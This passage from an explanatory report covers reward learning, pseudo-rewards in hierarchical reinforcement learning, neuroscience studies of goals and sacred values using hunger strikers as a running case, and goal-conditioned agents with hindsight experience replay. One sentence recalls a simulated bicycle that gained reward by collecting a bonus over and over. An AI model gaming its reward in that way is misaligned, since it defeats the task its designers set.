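I is the evidence for the option, k is the share of activity that leaks away at each step, and w is how strongly the options suppress one another. Suppose an option has an activity of 2, the other three options have 1 each, I is 0.8, and k and w are both 0.1. Without noise, the option's activity rises to 2 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 2.3.

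Older versions of the model used an option's reward value as the evidence for choosing it. The new version uses how well the option fits the goal, so a low rating counts as strong evidence when the task is to find the worst option. In the invented example below, the evidence is the rating when people choose the best option and 10 minus the rating when they choose the worst.

| Set | Ratings | Evidence when choosing the best | Evidence when choosing the worst |
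|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Unattractive | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 6, 7, 7, 8 |

An option reaches the threshold sooner when the evidence for it is stronger. Choosing the best option from an attractive set is therefore fast and choosing the worst is slow, while the reverse is true for an unattractive set. The simulations reproduced this reversal, as well as the finding that people choose faster when one item stands out.

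The new version of the model outperforms the old one, but this is only weak evidence for it, because the old version could never have explained the second task. A model that accumulates reward will pick the best product even when the task is to find the worst. Anyone who can follow the instruction to find the worst must convert the values somehow. The response times are more informative, because people could have followed the instruction correctly and still been quicker with sets of attractive products.

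The model also makes predictions about a task in which people rate a whole set instead of choosing from it. Frömer, Ting and colleagues (2025) tested these in *Goals shape dynamics of attention and selection for value-based decision-making*, with 44 people and preregistered predictions about response times. Participants chose the best item, chose the worst, rated how much they liked the set, or rated how much they disliked it. The reversal appeared again when they chose. When they rated, they were fastest with very good and very bad sets and slowest with middling ones, whether they were rating liking or disliking.

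The researchers also tracked participants' eyes and found that the goal affected which products people looked at. People choosing the best product looked longer at those they liked, and people choosing the worst looked longer at those they disliked. When people rated the whole set, they divided their time about evenly.

The model did not predict that people would be slower when choosing the worst option or rating their dislike. Frömer and colleagues suggest that converting values takes effort, or that an older tendency to approach rewards interferes. The second explanation resembles Boysen and Berntson's account of why chimpanzees fail to point to the smaller amount of food. If it is right, the tendency that slightly slows adults responding to pictures of products also leads chimpanzees to choose the wrong amount of sweets.

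### What the value network responded to

The scans covered the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which make up most of the brain's value network. The study compared how well four measures explained the activity there.

| Measure | Effect on activity | p |
|---|---|---|
| How much better the chosen item fitted the goal than the others did | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| How well the four items fitted the goal overall | 0.16 | 0.015 |
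| How attractive the four items were overall | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| How much more attractive the chosen item was than the others | −0.03 | 0.66 |

If the network compared products by how rewarding they were, its activity should have tracked the last measure. The researchers searched the rest of the brain for a region whose activity did and found none, even with a lenient threshold.

Participants liked sets that contained attractive products, regardless of how well the products fitted the goal. Someone looking for the worst of four good products still thought the set was good, and looking for bad products evidently did not make people like them. This may be why activity also followed how attractive the four items were overall.

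Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav consider two explanations of the signal for goal fit. It may reflect the evidence that people accumulate before they choose. It may instead reflect how the choice feels, since an item that clearly fits the goal is easy to choose, and people enjoy easy choices and feel confident about them. On the second explanation, a person who finds the worst product is rewarded by the ease of the choice, not by the product.

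### Subgoals and pseudo-rewards

Finding the worst product completes the task at once, but most goals take many steps, and a simple reinforcement learner is slow to learn which steps led to a late reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning leaves fewer steps to link to the reward by grouping actions into routines, each with its own subgoal. *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of making coffee, where adding cream brings the first sip closer but is not itself the reward.

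A hierarchical learner gives itself a pseudo-reward when it reaches a subgoal. It keeps a separate set of values for the routine and computes a separate error from them:

pseudo-reward error = pseudo-reward + V(next, within the routine) − V(now, within the routine)

The learner uses this error to learn how to add cream. It uses the ordinary reward prediction error, calculated for the routine as a whole, to learn whether adding cream was worth doing. Because pseudo-rewards don't count toward the total of real rewards, the learner can't raise that total by collecting them over and over, as the simulated bicycle did with its bonus. It can still waste time on badly chosen subgoals.

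### A package that moves

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues looked for this second error in people playing a simple video game. Players used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then to a house. The truck pointed in a new random direction after every move, so each move took some thought, which gave players a reason to prefer short routes. On some trials the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

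A package can move closer to the truck without shortening the whole journey, as long as it moves the same distance farther from the house. The places that keep the total the same lie on an ellipse with the truck at one focus and the house at the other. In the layout below, the journey always takes eight moves. The value of being n moves from a target is 0.9ⁿ, because a reward is worth a tenth less for each move of delay. The researchers' simulation used the same discount and similar proportions, with a total distance of 849 and a package whose distance from the truck jumped from 424 to 124 or 724.

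| Where the package lands | Truck to package | Package to house | Error for the delivery | Error for the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally far from the truck | 4 | 4 | 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 | 0.66 − 0.66 = 0 |
| Closer to the truck | 1 | 7 | 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24 |
| Farther from the truck | 7 | 1 | 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 | 0.48 − 0.66 = −0.18 |

An ordinary learner, rewarded only by deliveries, should ignore all three jumps. A hierarchical learner should treat the second as an improvement and the third as a setback. The first jump also moves the package, so comparing the other two with it helps to rule out a response to movement alone.

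The first experiment recorded electrical activity from the scalps of nine people. When the package jumped farther away, they showed a negative wave like the one that follows disappointing feedback about rewards. In a scanner, 30 other people showed more activity in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the more the jump lengthened the drive to the package. The habenula, a small structure that can suppress midbrain dopamine cells, was also more active after these jumps than after the neutral jump. In a third experiment, 14 people saw the package jump closer, and activity in the right nucleus accumbens, but not the left, rose with the size of the predicted error.

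### Whether anyone wanted the package

A simpler possible explanation for these responses is that players found picking up the package rewarding. An ordinary learner would then react to the jumps too, because a closer package would mean an earlier reward. To test this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues let 22 people choose which of two packages to deliver. If picking up a package was rewarding, people should have favoured the nearer one when the total distances were similar.

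Total distance strongly affected people's choices (a coefficient of −7.6), but distance to the package had almost no effect (−0.16, p = 0.43), even when the two journeys were of similar length. The brain had responded to progress towards the package, although people showed no sign of wanting to reach it for its own sake. On this evidence, the response could be a record of how one part of the job is going, which helps a person do the job better.

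The package also fails Craig's test, since players who reached it went straight on to the house. But the players already knew what to do, so the task could not show whether progress towards a package teaches new actions. The house was not an obvious reward either. It differed from the package in that reaching it completed the delivery, but in the first scanning experiment each delivery earned players only the word "Congratulations!" on the screen, and they received a standard payment for taking part.

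A later study weakened the comparison with reward. Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, in *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned 30 people whose package sometimes jumped closer. The medial prefrontal cortex became more active, as it had when the package jumped farther away. The region therefore seems to respond to unexpected changes in distance in either direction. Such a response could help a learner pay attention and learn more from the event, but it could not show which actions to repeat. The nucleus accumbens did not respond, although the study had more than twice as many people as the earlier experiment with closer packages.

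In a second experiment, with 40 people, each jump changed both the distance to the package and the length of the whole journey. This time the medial prefrontal cortex responded only to the change in the whole journey. The researchers had expected it to respond to both, and suggest that it follows whichever level of the task a person is attending to. They also note that the two changes were moderately correlated, which made a separate effect of the package harder to detect. An unexpected tip of 25 points, which players could later exchange for money, activated part of the striatum, but changes in distance produced no reliable response in the ventral striatum.

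If dopamine carried both kinds of error, the rest of the brain would need to tell them apart. A learner that mistook progress for reward could come to prefer tasks with easy subgoals to tasks with larger rewards. *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making* (Mas-Herrero, Sescousse and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a visitor going from a hotel to a conference. One bus stops outside the hotel but leaves the visitor with a ten-minute walk at the other end. Another stops ten minutes' walk from the hotel and would get them there sooner. The visitor takes the first bus because catching a bus is the first subgoal and they like to reach it quickly.

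### Two keys that pay the same

To find out whether people make this mistake, Mas-Herrero and colleagues gave 20 students a choice between two keys. Each key fitted its own kind of box, and students could collect any money inside only if the box opened. One key often opened its boxes, but they seldom contained money, while the other seldom opened its boxes, but they often contained money.

| | Key that opens more boxes | Key that opens fewer boxes |
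|---|---|---|
| Chance that the box opens | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance that an open box contains money | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of money overall | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Reward prediction error when the box opens | 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 | 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 |
| Pseudo-reward error when the box opens | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

The table shows the errors of a learner who already knows the odds and counts an open box as a pseudo-reward of 1. Such a learner has no financial reason to prefer either key. On two-thirds of trials, the students had to use whichever key appeared, so that they would learn about both equally well.

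When free to choose, the students picked the key that opened more boxes 58% of the time (p = 0.02). The preference grew from 54% in the first half of the experiment to 62% in the second. Eight of the 20 students clearly favoured that key, and none clearly favoured the other. Another 19 people developed a similar preference when they did the same task with arbitrary symbols instead of keys and locks. The preference therefore did not come from a lifetime of finding it useful to open things.

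Activity in the ventral striatum followed both the reward errors and the pseudo-reward errors. Students whose striatum responded more strongly to pseudo-reward errors than to reward errors more strongly preferred the key that opened more boxes (r = 0.57). Neither response alone predicted the preference, and a correlation among 20 people is a rough estimate. Still, unlike the truck experiments, this one linked people's choices to their own brain responses to progress.

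A wish to know the outcome early can't explain the preference. When a box stayed locked, people knew at once that it would pay nothing, and this happened with 70% of the less popular key's boxes. Mas-Herrero and colleagues consider it possible that an open box became attractive because it sometimes led to money, which would make it a conditioned reinforcer, like the light in Parkinson's experiment with rats.

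The students may also have made a simple forecasting mistake. If they used the keys equally often, they would find money in 42% of the open boxes. If they then treated all open boxes alike, they would value the first key at 0.7 × 0.42 ≈ 0.29 and the second at 0.3 × 0.42 ≈ 0.13, and would prefer the first even if they cared only about money. The truck players could see the length of both journeys, so they did not need to learn the value of a package from experience, which could explain why they showed no similar bias.

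The two keys paid equally well, so the students gave up no money by preferring the one that opened more boxes. Someone who is indifferent between two options may choose for a trivial reason. In a stricter experiment, the experimenter would tell people the odds and make the key that opens more boxes pay slightly less. People who still chose it would be giving up money to see a box open. The experimenter could then announce that all the boxes were empty and see whether people kept choosing that key.

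## Causes for which people give up food, money or safety

In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in Northern Ireland's Maze prison, demanding in effect that the British government treat them as political prisoners. Bobby Sands, the first to die, refused food for 66 days. Unlike the students who liked opening boxes, who gave up nothing to do so, a hunger striker gives up food, the standard example of a primary reward, and may die and lose every later reward.

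Doctors who attend hunger strikers report that hunger pangs usually fade after the first few days, so a striker does not have to resist the same craving for two months. Many strikers also expect to win, and for them refusing food is a risky way of bargaining. It is harder to explain why a striker keeps refusing food after losing hope of living to see the demand met.

### Food and freedom on one scale

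Perhaps the brain values everything in a common currency, and the cause is worth more to the hunger striker than food. Ainslie says in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024) that brain imaging has confirmed theories of this kind. The currency might be valence, the pleasant or unpleasant part of a feeling. In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers reports growing agreement that people make intuitive decisions by comparing valence. They imagine each option and generally take the one that feels best. On this account, a striker who imagines eating feels ashamed, and the shame outweighs the pleasure of the meal.

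Beliefs can change these feelings, as when wine tastes better because the drinker believes it is expensive. Carruthers gives the example of jumping from an aeroplane, which may be terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the jumper believes they are wearing a working parachute. A political conviction could similarly make food repellent.

Some philosophers think valence is an instruction to get more or less of the present experience. Carruthers points out that if they are right, and if valence underlies all decisions, then people always act to secure experiences for themselves, and even a hunger striker is starving for the sake of their own feelings. He argues instead that valence represents how good or bad a thing is, which allows the striker's feeling to be about the cause.

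In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues described peace deals to Jewish settlers and to Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required a compromise over land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right of return. Some participants treated these as sacred values, meaning values they refused to trade for material benefits. Adding money to the deal made these participants angrier and more supportive of violence, while a symbolic concession from the other side, such as an apology, made them less opposed. These reactions are hard to explain if people value everything on a single scale, because then adding money should never make an offer less attractive, and a large enough payment should end a hunger strike.

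A defender of the common currency needs to explain why freedom is worth so much to the striker without relying on the choice itself. They may be right that the money was an insult with a negative value larger than the payment. But if they can always assign a new value after seeing the choice, no choice could count against the theory.

### Where the value of a cause could come from

Seth Herd, who has worked on computer models of decision-making in the brain, suggests in *Human preferences as RL critic values* that when people say they value freedom, their idea of freedom triggers dopamine because their brains have learned to predict reward from it. Herd regards this as Montague's theory that ideas can act as rewards, but in this report's terms a prediction of reward belongs to the value function rather than to the reward itself. The idea of freedom would be like the click that came before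 the apple, except that the person stopped thinking about the predicted reward long ago.

If a brain could reward itself just by thinking about freedom, it would have no reason to do anything else. Herd proposes that the brain learns to tell daydreams from plans that are likely to work. Rodents learn something similar when one light predicts food only if a second light is off.

One reader objected that heroin would excite anybody's reward system, yet people who have never tried it can sincerely not want it. The reader concluded that preferences lie partly in learned habits of action, which the predictions helped to train but do not fully describe. Herd replied that people who avoid heroin are also predicting what life as an addict would be like. A hunger striker who refuses soup could similarly be predicting how it would feel to have given in.

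If Herd is right, a cause should lose its appeal when it stops leading to anything good. A prisoner whose politics had brought only losses for ten years should care less about those politics than at the start. Devotion that lasted through those years would count against the theory, unless something else had kept rewarding it.

Other people's approval is an obvious possible reward for giving up food, money or safety for a cause. Byrnes argues that a hunger striker's desire to eat and desire for freedom both come from innate drives. The striker may want freedom because it leads to something else, and want that for a further reason, but Byrnes thinks the chain of reasons must end at something that feels good or bad because of an innate drive. He adds that a game-playing program whose reward is always zero will act at random for ever and never start fighting for justice.

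Byrnes proposes that people have a drive that makes it pleasant to be approved of by friends and by people they admire. Imagining their approval gives a weaker form of the same pleasure, and he suspects that most people do this thousands of times a day. This would explain why a hunger striker makes plans to resist hunger but hardly ever makes plans to give in to it. To make a vow or ask a friend to hold them to it, people have to picture themselves from the outside, which brings to mind what others would think.

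The argument about where the questions end shows that people must want something for itself, but not that this thing must be innate. The rats that worked for a light after the sugar had been spoiled seem to have valued something their genes did not specify. Byrnes could reply that the light got its value from sugar, which rats like innately. But a value that came from an innate reward may no longer depend on it. If the cause's value to the striker still depends on approval, the striker should give up when the approval stops.

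It is also uncertain whether approval is an innate reward. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied help others and seek closeness without prompting. Herd looked for hard evidence that approval is innately rewarding and found none. Byrnes himself describes the brain cells that would produce a drive for approval as hypothetical.

Byrnes allows the imagined audience to include historical figures and film characters, so even a hunger striker who fasted in secret, against the wishes of everyone they knew, could still be seeking approval. A better test of his account would be a person who is indifferent to approval, as Byrnes believes many sociopaths are. If such a person starved for a principle with nothing to gain, that would be strong evidence against his account.

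Both accounts also have to explain how people come to value something as abstract as freedom. Experiments on learned rewards use lights and tones, which an animal can see or hear. Rigoli suggests that people generalise from concrete rewards. In his example, someone learns from other people's approval to value going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents. The person's brain then infers what these have in common, and the person starts to pursue "respecting tradition" as an end in new situations.

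A hunger striker might have won approval for sharing food parcels, refusing to inform on others and refusing to wear a prison uniform. If the striker's brain inferred that the common element was loyalty, a hunger strike could become attractive even though nobody had ever praised the striker for not eating. Rigoli says this idea is speculative and untested. Finding that people value only the particular acts that earned them approval would be evidence against it.

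He also describes a shorter route, imitative incentive learning, in which a person adopts a goal because someone else pursues it. A prisoner could then join the strike after watching a cellmate, even if he had never received approval for similar acts.

Rigoli notes that people tend to acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them. This fits the idea that people learn these values, but learned rewards usually fade when no other reward follows them. He suggests that as people age, they may become less likely both to gain new ends and to lose old ones. Alternatively, everyday approval may keep renewing the values, in which case they still depend on it.

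### Satisfaction that the striker supplies

In Ainslie's account of money, people keep self-made pleasures fresh by tying them to rare events. The account also applies to other pursuits, such as solitaire. A player could claim a win at any time, but knows that cheating would make winning worthless.

Ainslie's 2024 article extends this to beliefs. A belief can be rewarding without predicting anything if it stands out from the alternatives, perhaps because of a striking coincidence or the support of an authority. His examples include the belief that eating a certain food is morally wrong. He writes that a good enough story can become a goal in itself. For the hunger striker, the story might be that of a prisoner who cannot be broken, and each refused meal would give the striker another reason to believe it.

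The striker still has to get past dinner. Ainslie holds that people overvalue rewards that are close in time, which he describes with a hyperbolic curve:

present value = A / (1 + kD)

Hyperbolic discounting gives a delayed reward the value A/(1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a hunger striker can eat a meal worth 6 at once or refuse it for a satisfaction worth 10 a day later. The day before the meal, eating is worth 6/2 = 3 and refusing is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the striker intends to refuse. When the tray arrives, eating is worth 6 and refusing is worth 10/2 = 5, so the striker eats.

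Ainslie's solution is for the hunger striker to treat tonight's choice as deciding the choices that follow. If eating tonight means eating every night, the values for all those nights add up.

| Evenings that the choice settles | Value of eating | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 11 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |

The striker refuses food when four evenings are at stake, despite liking it as much as before. A principle such as "I do not eat until they give in" turns many small choices into one large choice. It also makes a single lapse very damaging, because the striker can no longer believe that tonight's choice determines the later ones.

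On this account, a cause differs from an addiction only in its time course. Ainslie would call the striker's hunger a temporary preference, and a goal is whatever persists through such preferences. If the account is right, sacrifice should become less satisfying when it becomes easy or routine, and a striker who secretly takes sugar should get much less out of the strike. Finding neither effect would be evidence against the account. But because the reward is internal, inferring it from the striker's persistence explains nothing, so researchers would need to measure the satisfaction separately.

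### After the decision to strike

Carruthers says that people generally choose the option that feels best unless it conflicts with their existing goals. A hunger striker on the thirtieth day has such a goal. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, propose that committing to a goal changes what the brain treats as valuable. On their account, people weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal, but once they have committed to it, progress towards it releases dopamine and matters more to them than almost anything else.

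A person who would never plan to spend an evening sorting a child's Lego can find it hard to stop once they start, because each sorted brick is visible progress. Some people have reportedly died after playing video games for days without a break. Progress in a hunger strike is equally clear, since each day without food adds one to the count.

On this theory, the striker may not value the cause more than life when calmly comparing the two. They made that comparison once, before the strike, and have been pursuing a goal since then. O'Reilly and colleagues hold, however, that even the most abstract goal must get its value from rewards that evolution has built in, not from commitment alone. They count social rewards, understanding and a sense of order among these.

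Under this theory, an active goal probably lasts for hours or at most a few days, so a long strike would require the striker to commit again and again, and the careful weighing of costs should return each time. The World Medical Association's guidelines tell doctors to check every day whether a hunger striker wants to continue, which gives the striker a regular chance to reconsider. If strikers calmly reaffirmed their decision each morning for weeks, commitment alone could not explain their persistence. The theory has little direct evidence so far. It is based partly on everyday observations, and a first computer model of it has been tried on a simple foraging task.

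In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield question whether animals have an external reward function. They propose that animals keep track of their current state and the states they want to be in. In their account, an outcome is valuable if it brings the animal closer to a state it wants. The proposal resembles Keramati and Gutkin's theory of bodily needs, but the goals need not be bodily.

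We can apply Keramati and Gutkin's squared distances to the striker. Suppose the striker is 3 units short of food and 8 units short of winning the demand, for a total of 3² + 8² = 73. Eating would remove the food shortfall but set the campaign back by 1 unit, raising the total to 0² + 9² = 81, so the striker refuses. If the food shortfall rises to 6, the total before eating is 6² + 8² = 100, and eating would reduce it to 81, so the striker would eat.

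With these numbers, the strike ends when the striker gets hungry enough. A person who starves to death must either feel less hunger than their body's condition warrants or regard giving in as a much larger setback than these numbers reflect. The first is at least partly plausible because hunger pangs fade. The theory also implies that a striker who wins will stop caring about the demand, as Craig's animals stopped searching. If the striker took up another demand the next day, the real goal must have been something broader. The theory explains less well how winning political status became one of the striker's goals.

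### Wanting as a kind of reward learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that anything a person wants for its own sake is a reward by definition. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he observes that desires usually come with motivation, pleasure and a role in reward learning. He claims that only the role in reward learning is essential, and that motivation and pleasure are common effects of desire. On this view, wanting justice for its own sake means having a brain in which the thought that justice has been done helps produce the signal that drives reward learning. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder build a moral theory on this account in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), where a good person is roughly someone who wants what is right for its own sake.

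If they are right, justice is already a reward for a striker who wants it for its own sake, however much the strike hurts. The theory accounts well for desires that do not lead to action. Schroeder's example is someone who wants a committee to reach a decision without their interference. This person can't act on the desire without frustrating it, so Schroeder concludes that a desire need not involve any motivation. David Wall disagreed in *Are There Passive Desires?* (2009), arguing that such cases are compatible with the traditional view that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about.

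A more basic objection is that learning seems to be the wrong test of what someone wants. A hunger striker who could no longer learn from reward because of brain damage might still refuse food and give the cause as the reason. Schroeder would have to say that this person did not want justice, though most people would say that they obviously did. Schroeder can answer that science sometimes corrects ordinary usage, much as chemists decided what counts as gold, but then the theory depends on the science being right.

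The science of dopamine is less settled than it was in 2004, because dopamine now seems to support learning about neutral events too. To distinguish wanting something for itself from wanting it as a means, Schroeder also needs a way to exclude the click that only predicts apple, since the click helps produce the same signal.

In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013), Richard Holton and Kent Berridge argue that dopamine can create a desire for a drug without the person first judging that the drug is good or expecting to enjoy it. The desire can then last long after the pleasure has gone. If this can happen with drugs, new goals of any kind might form without any expected value.

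In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge stimulated the central amygdala of rats whenever the animals touched a rod that gave them an electric shock. Many of the rats became attracted to the rod and touched it repeatedly. They also pursued cues associated with it. They had ample opportunity to learn that the rod hurt, so it is hard to explain their behaviour as a mistaken expectation of pleasure. The stimulation itself could have been the reward, although rats in earlier work from the same laboratory showed little interest in the stimulation alone.

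A hunger striker might become attached to a cause in a similar way, perhaps at a funeral or during a riot, when a flag or slogan happened to be present at a moment of strong emotion. If so, argument should not weaken the attachment, and the striker should sometimes experience it as alien, as many addicts experience their craving. Most hunger strikers instead seem to defend the cause at length and to experience their hunger as alien. This doesn't refute the idea, since people are good at finding reasons for what they already want, but a striker who gave up the cause after learning that it rested on a falsehood would be hard to explain this way.

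### Electric shocks for the secret of a magic trick

Because it would be unethical to make people starve for a cause in an experiment, researchers can instead test whether people will accept pain for something of no practical use, and whether the brain responds to it as it does to food. According to *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020), people and other animals often seek information that cannot help them decide anything, as if it were valuable in itself.

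In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed hungry people videos of magic tricks and pictures of food. After each one, a wheel of fortune displayed the odds of a gamble, in which the chance of losing ranged from about 17% to 83%. Participants who gambled and won might learn the trick's secret or receive the food after the experiment. Those who lost could expect an electric shock. All of them had already felt a sample shock, and they wore the electrodes throughout.

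The 32 participants in the first experiment gambled more often when they were more curious about a trick or wanted the food more. A higher rating raised the odds of gambling by almost the same factor for tricks (3.19) as for food (3.15). To test whether curiosity made people feel luckier, the researchers asked another 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding. Curiosity had no detectable effect on the estimates.

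Another 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of tricks. The nucleus accumbens was more active while they looked at the trick, question or food if they then accepted the gamble. The caudate (another part of the striatum) and the dopamine regions of the midbrain were also more active while they were deciding if they chose to accept. The pattern was similar for curiosity and hunger, although food had a somewhat stronger effect on both choices and accumbens activity.

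This is good evidence for a common scale, since answers and food had similar effects on how much risk people would take. It is weaker evidence that an abstract idea can become a reward. Rigoli cites research suggesting that curiosity is innate, and O'Reilly and colleagues include understanding among the built-in rewards. The answer to a trivia question is abstract, but the desire for answers may be as old as the desire for company. A shock that people have agreed to in a laboratory is also a small sacrifice compared with a hunger strike.

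Curiosity can draw people to something they will not enjoy. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 38 people who inflated a virtual balloon for points and lost the points if it burst. After banking their points, they could wait up to six seconds to find out how much further they could have gone. They chose to look 52% of the time. Looking made them feel worse, and the more points they had missed, the worse they felt.

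The caudate and midbrain were more active when people chose to look, but the difference in the accumbens was not significant. Once people saw the answer, the accumbens and caudate were more active when they had missed more points. So these regions responded more to news that made people feel worse, which is one more reason not to treat such activity as a sign of pleasure. The information was useless because the balloon's limit was random. People may not have believed that, since they pumped more on the next balloon after learning that they had missed a lot of points.

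In *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, people who chose to see images of death, violence or harm showed more activity in the striatum while they waited for the image. The researchers warn against concluding that the choice was rewarding.

### Beliefs that people refuse to sell

If a cause works like food or a good answer, the brain's reward regions should respond to it. Gregory Berns and colleagues looked for this response in *The Price of Your Soul* (2012). They scanned 32 American adults while they read pairs of statements about themselves, some trivial ("You are a tea drinker") and some about matters such as abortion and gay marriage, and chose the one in each pair that they agreed with. The participants then took part in an auction, where they could earn up to $100 for each belief by signing a document that stated the opposite. The researchers counted a belief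 as sacred if the participant kept it out of the auction.

Statements about sacred values produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which other researchers have linked to judgements of right and wrong, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people retrieve rules. They did not produce more activity in reward regions. Berns and colleagues concluded that people handle sacred values by applying rules rather than weighing gains and losses. On this view, a hunger striker refuses food because of a rule such as "we do not give in", without weighing the cause against a meal.

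The finding counts against the theories that tie abstract goals to reward, but not decisively. The auction came after the scans, so the researchers scanned people while they read about their beliefs, not while they turned down money for them. A person can read "You believe in God" without wanting anything at that moment. Even a sentence about someone's favorite food might produce little response.

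In 2019, Nafees Hamid and colleagues scanned the brains of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona while asking how willing they were to fight and die for various values. The supporters said they were more willing when the value was sacred to them, and parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex involved in weighing costs were less active. This supports Berns's view that people do not calculate in such cases.

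In the same year, however, Clara Pretus and colleagues found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the brain's main valuation areas, was more active when Pakistani supporters of the Kashmiri cause said they were more willing to fight and die for a value. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was less active, and the connection between the two areas was weaker. In the dieters, by contrast, the dorsolateral area had been more active when they resisted cake. Perhaps a person who is ready to die for a cause wants the sacrifice more than the alternative, and so isn't restraining an appetite. If so, a sacred value can be highly valuable to the brain even if the person refuses to put a price on it.

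Other people's behaviour seems to affect which values become sacred. In a 2018 experiment, Pretus and colleagues scanned 38 young men of Moroccan origin in Spain while they played a computer ball game. When the other players stopped passing them the ball, the men became more willing to fight and die for values they had not considered sacred. Their brain responses to these values also became more like their responses to sacred ones. Byrnes could take this as support, since a person who has just lost some people's approval has a reason to seek it from others. But the rejection might simply have made the men angry.

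A person may be following a rule and seeking a reward at the same time. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people learn the rules around them, obey them and punish those who don't, often quickly and without deliberation. It also discusses whether the motivation to follow a rule is basic or derives from other motives, such as fear of punishment. If it is basic, obeying the rule could be an end in itself. The striker's brain would retrieve the rule and then value keeping to it. A brain scan could show either process, depending on whether the striker was reading about the rule or deciding what to give up for it.

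## Artificial agents rewarded for reaching any state they are given

On Clark's reading of Montague, the brain has a socket for rewards, and people can plug an idea into it in place of food. Engineers have built something like this socket into artificial agents. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent receives a goal, g, along with its view of the current state, s. Its reward function is

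R(s, g) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise

The goal can be any state the designers can describe, such as a position in a maze or a string of digits. It doesn't have to lead to anything else, and nobody has to pair it with an existing reward, the way experimenters paired the rats' light with sugar.

### One value function for many goals

Suppose an agent moves between five rooms in a row, A to E, and the episode ends when it reaches its goal. With the same discount as in the truck game, a room n moves from the goal has a value of 0.9ⁿ.

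| Agent's room | Value if the goal is A | Value if the goal is C | Value if the goal is E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1 |

Each column is an ordinary value function for one goal. An agent in room B with goal A compares the rooms on either side, finds 1 on the left and 0.81 on the right, and goes left. With goal E, it finds 0.66 on the left and 0.81 on the right, and goes right. It can change direction without new learning because the table already covers both goals.

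A table is enough for five rooms, but for anything larger, engineers usually train a single neural network that takes the state and the goal together and estimates the value. Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced this design in 2015 and called it universal value function approximators. Unlike with a separate table for each goal, what the network learns about one goal can improve its estimates for others.

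### A target that random search almost never finds

The agent can fill in these values only if it sometimes reaches its goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple puzzle to show how badly learning can fail otherwise. The agent starts with a random string of n bits (zeros and ones) and receives another random string as its goal. Each move flips one bit, and the agent has n moves. A person would flip the bits that differ from the goal and finish in time, but the agent starts out not knowing how the goal relates to its moves.

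In the original puzzle, every move that misses the target earns −1 instead of 0. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the version in which reaching the target earns 1 and missing it earns 0. Either way, all moves look equally good until the agent first succeeds.

There are 2ⁿ possible strings, and the agent can visit at most n new ones in an episode. If its moves don't depend on the goal, its chance of success is therefore at most n/(2ⁿ − 1).

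| Bits | Possible strings | Best chance of success in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 6 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1 in 630 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 in 52,000 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 1 in 27 billion |
| 50 | About 1,100 trillion | 1 in 23 trillion |

Over 160,000 episodes, such an agent would succeed at most about 250 times with 13 bits and about three times with 20. With 40 bits it would almost certainly never succeed. Engineers sometimes encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for visiting new states, but that would not help here because the table's figures are already for an agent that never visits the same string twice.

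Suppose an agent starts at 0000 with the goal 1101 but ends up in a different state. Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed pretending afterwards that it had been aiming for the state it reached.

| Move | String afterwards | Reward for the real goal, 1101 | Reward if the goal had been 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the second bit | 0100 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the third bit | 0110 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the second bit back | 0010 | 0 | 0 |
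| Flip the fourth bit | 0011 | 0 | 1 |

The agent stores the episode twice, once with each goal. It can do this because the goal affects which moves it chooses but not what a move does to the string. The learning method must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from moves made for a different purpose.

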